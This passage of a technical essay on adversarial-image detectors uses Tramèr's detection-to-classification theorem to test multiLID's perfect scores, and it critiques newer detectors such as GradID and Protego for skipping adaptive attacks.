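### What perfect detection would imply

A theorem by Tramèr gives another reason to doubt that multiLID's perfect scores would survive an adaptive attack. He proves that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects an image.

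Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image x by at most ε/2, producing x′. If the detector accepts x′, the new classifier uses the label that comes with it. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

The search always finds an image, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of x′, and therefore within ε of x. The original system correctly labels every accepted image within ε of x, so the new classifier gives the right answer. The same reasoning explains why an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

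To apply this to multiLID, we can use a bound that Tramèr gives for detectors with known error rates:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ clean accuracy − false-positive rate − miss rate

The wide residual network on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 96%, and multiLID made no detection errors on it. If multiLID also made no errors against adaptive attackers at 8/255, the system's robust accuracy with detection would be at least 96%, and by the theorem it could be turned into a classifier with 96% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best figure that Tramèr cites for 4/255 is about 79%, for classifiers trained without extra data. Even if multiLID's error rates were 1.5% of each kind, about the highest consistent with no errors on 200 clean and 200 attacked images, the 96% would fall only to 93%.

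The 79% dates from 2021, and robust classifiers have improved since, so the gap is now smaller. But the implied classifier would also lose no accuracy under attack, unlike any robust classifier that researchers know how to train. The ImageNet result would be even more surprising, because MultiLID's perfect scores there imply 80% robust accuracy at 4/255, while the classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached 55% at 1/255 and 30% at 5/255.

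The main objection is that the new classifier is too slow to use, because searching every image near x′ is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr can't rule out that slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones, but he points out that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness. The evidence suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of training data, since adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, so its success would be remarkable even if it were too slow to run.

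Tramèr applied the same check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The table shows four detectors discussed earlier. Its first row comes from an entry labelled only "Ma et al. (2018)", most likely the LID detector.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
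|---|---|---|---|
| LID (probably) | MNIST, L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

This check can identify claims that are too good to believe, but the last row shows that a modest claim can also be wrong. The claim in *The Odds are Odd* about its noise-based detector looked plausible by this measure, but a later adaptive attack broke the detector completely.

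The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at ε, though the detector rejects some clean images. Researchers can therefore hope for detectors that withstand perturbations about twice as large as the best classifiers do, at the same accuracy. Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, are consistent with this. One detector has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, close to the 39% guaranteed at 4/255 for the best certified classifier that Tramèr considers.

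None of this contradicts the multiLID measurements. Tramèr treats results on fixed attacks as estimates of worst-case performance, but the multiLID paper explicitly doesn't claim that its results hold in the worst case. The theorem shows how large a discovery multiLID would be if they did.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer detection papers still mostly rely on fixed attacks. *GradID*, the gradient-based detector mentioned earlier, dates from December 2025. *PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for vision transformers, which are networks that divide an image into patches. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses Mahalanobis distance to detect adversarial images, machine-written text, watermarks and factual errors. The last two papers compare their detectors with LID.

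| Detector | Attacks tested | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| *GradID* | FGSM, PGD, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner; AutoAttack on SVHN only | None; left to future work |
| Protego | FGSM, PGD, BIM, Carlini-Wagner, a momentum version of BIM, Patch-Fool | None |
| Unified framework | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner; Diff-PGD on ImageNet | None listed |

*GradID* reports detection rates between 92.7% and 100% on CIFAR-10. Its detector accepts only values between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those measured on 1,000 clean images. This range excludes about 20% of clean images by construction, so the reported detection rates come with a false-positive rate of about 20%.

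A more basic problem is that *GradID* defines the gradient using each image's true label, which a real defender doesn't know for a new image. The true label also reveals the classifier's mistakes, because the loss on that label and its gradient are large when the classifier is confidently wrong and small when it gets a clean image right. If the experiments followed this definition, the detector may only have been responding to misclassification. Repeating them with the classifier's predicted label would settle this, and would be worth doing before any adaptive test.

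Wu and colleagues write that Protego can "effectively withstand adaptive attacks", but none of their experiments tests this. Protego is a single linear layer that takes the transformer's activations as input, so its gradient is easy to compute and an adaptive test would take little effort. On ImageNet, its AUC ranged from 0.92 to 1, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for LID with ten neighbours.

Some of those attacks were weak even against the classifier alone. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for only 50 steps and fooled two of the three transformers on 33% and 40% of images. A well-tuned version usually fools an undefended classifier on nearly every image.

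Zhang and colleagues make more limited claims. Their method matched or beat the older detectors in easier tests, such as FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10, but did worse than the standard Mahalanobis detector against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool on CIFAR-100. They suggest their estimates become unstable with many classes and dimensions. All five of their attacks target only the classifier, so the comparison ranks detectors against familiar attacks but doesn't show which is hardest to evade.

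Researchers in this area can run adaptive tests. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues ran one on their LID detector for CLIP in 2026, and the resulting drop on Flickr30k is more informative than results from more fixed attacks would have been.

### When a weaker test is enough

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a series of levels for testing detectors of out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those the classifier learned from. The first level uses adversarial examples from a shared dataset with standard settings, and the last uses adaptive attacks. Peter Lorenz, who also led the work on multiLID, and his colleagues included the last level "for integrity", but they don't believe robustness to adaptive attacks is the ultimate goal for this kind of detector.

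This is reasonable when nobody is trying to fool the system. A wildlife camera has to detect an unfamiliar species or a dirty lens, and neither changes in response to the detector. Adversarial images are then useful as a stress test, and a detector that fails on them may still catch these problems. Even the first level is informative, because Lorenz and colleagues rate only two of the 16 detectors they examined as at least partly robust to attacks on the classifier.

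A detector tuned to known attacks could also be useful in forensics, where an investigator might want to know which images in a collection came from a particular tool. The images already exist, so their maker can't alter them to evade the detector, and multiLID's accuracy on the attacks it was trained on would be an advantage. The investigator would still need clean images from the same source to check the false-positive rate.

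The case for testing only against fixed attacks is weaker when an opponent exists but supposedly doesn't know about the detector. A private system that limits attempts and doesn't reveal why it rejected an image might stop people who use published attacks unchanged. But secrecy can fail, and an attacker who sees only whether an image got through can still learn by trial and error. A fixed-attack test is therefore enough only if the system's owner can explain why attackers won't find out about the detector or get many attempts. People have a strong reason to keep trying to get past face recognition at a locked door or a filter for banned images, so a fixed-attack result is a poor basis for relying on a detector there.

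Even against an oblivious attacker, a fair test would vary the attack's norm, budget and confidence, because someone who has never heard of the detector can still choose a different norm, a smaller budget or a higher confidence. Raising the confidence was enough to weaken LID badly in tests by Lu and colleagues. The test would also include attacks that the detector wasn't trained on. MultiLID's transfer results suggest that MultiLID would struggle even with this test.
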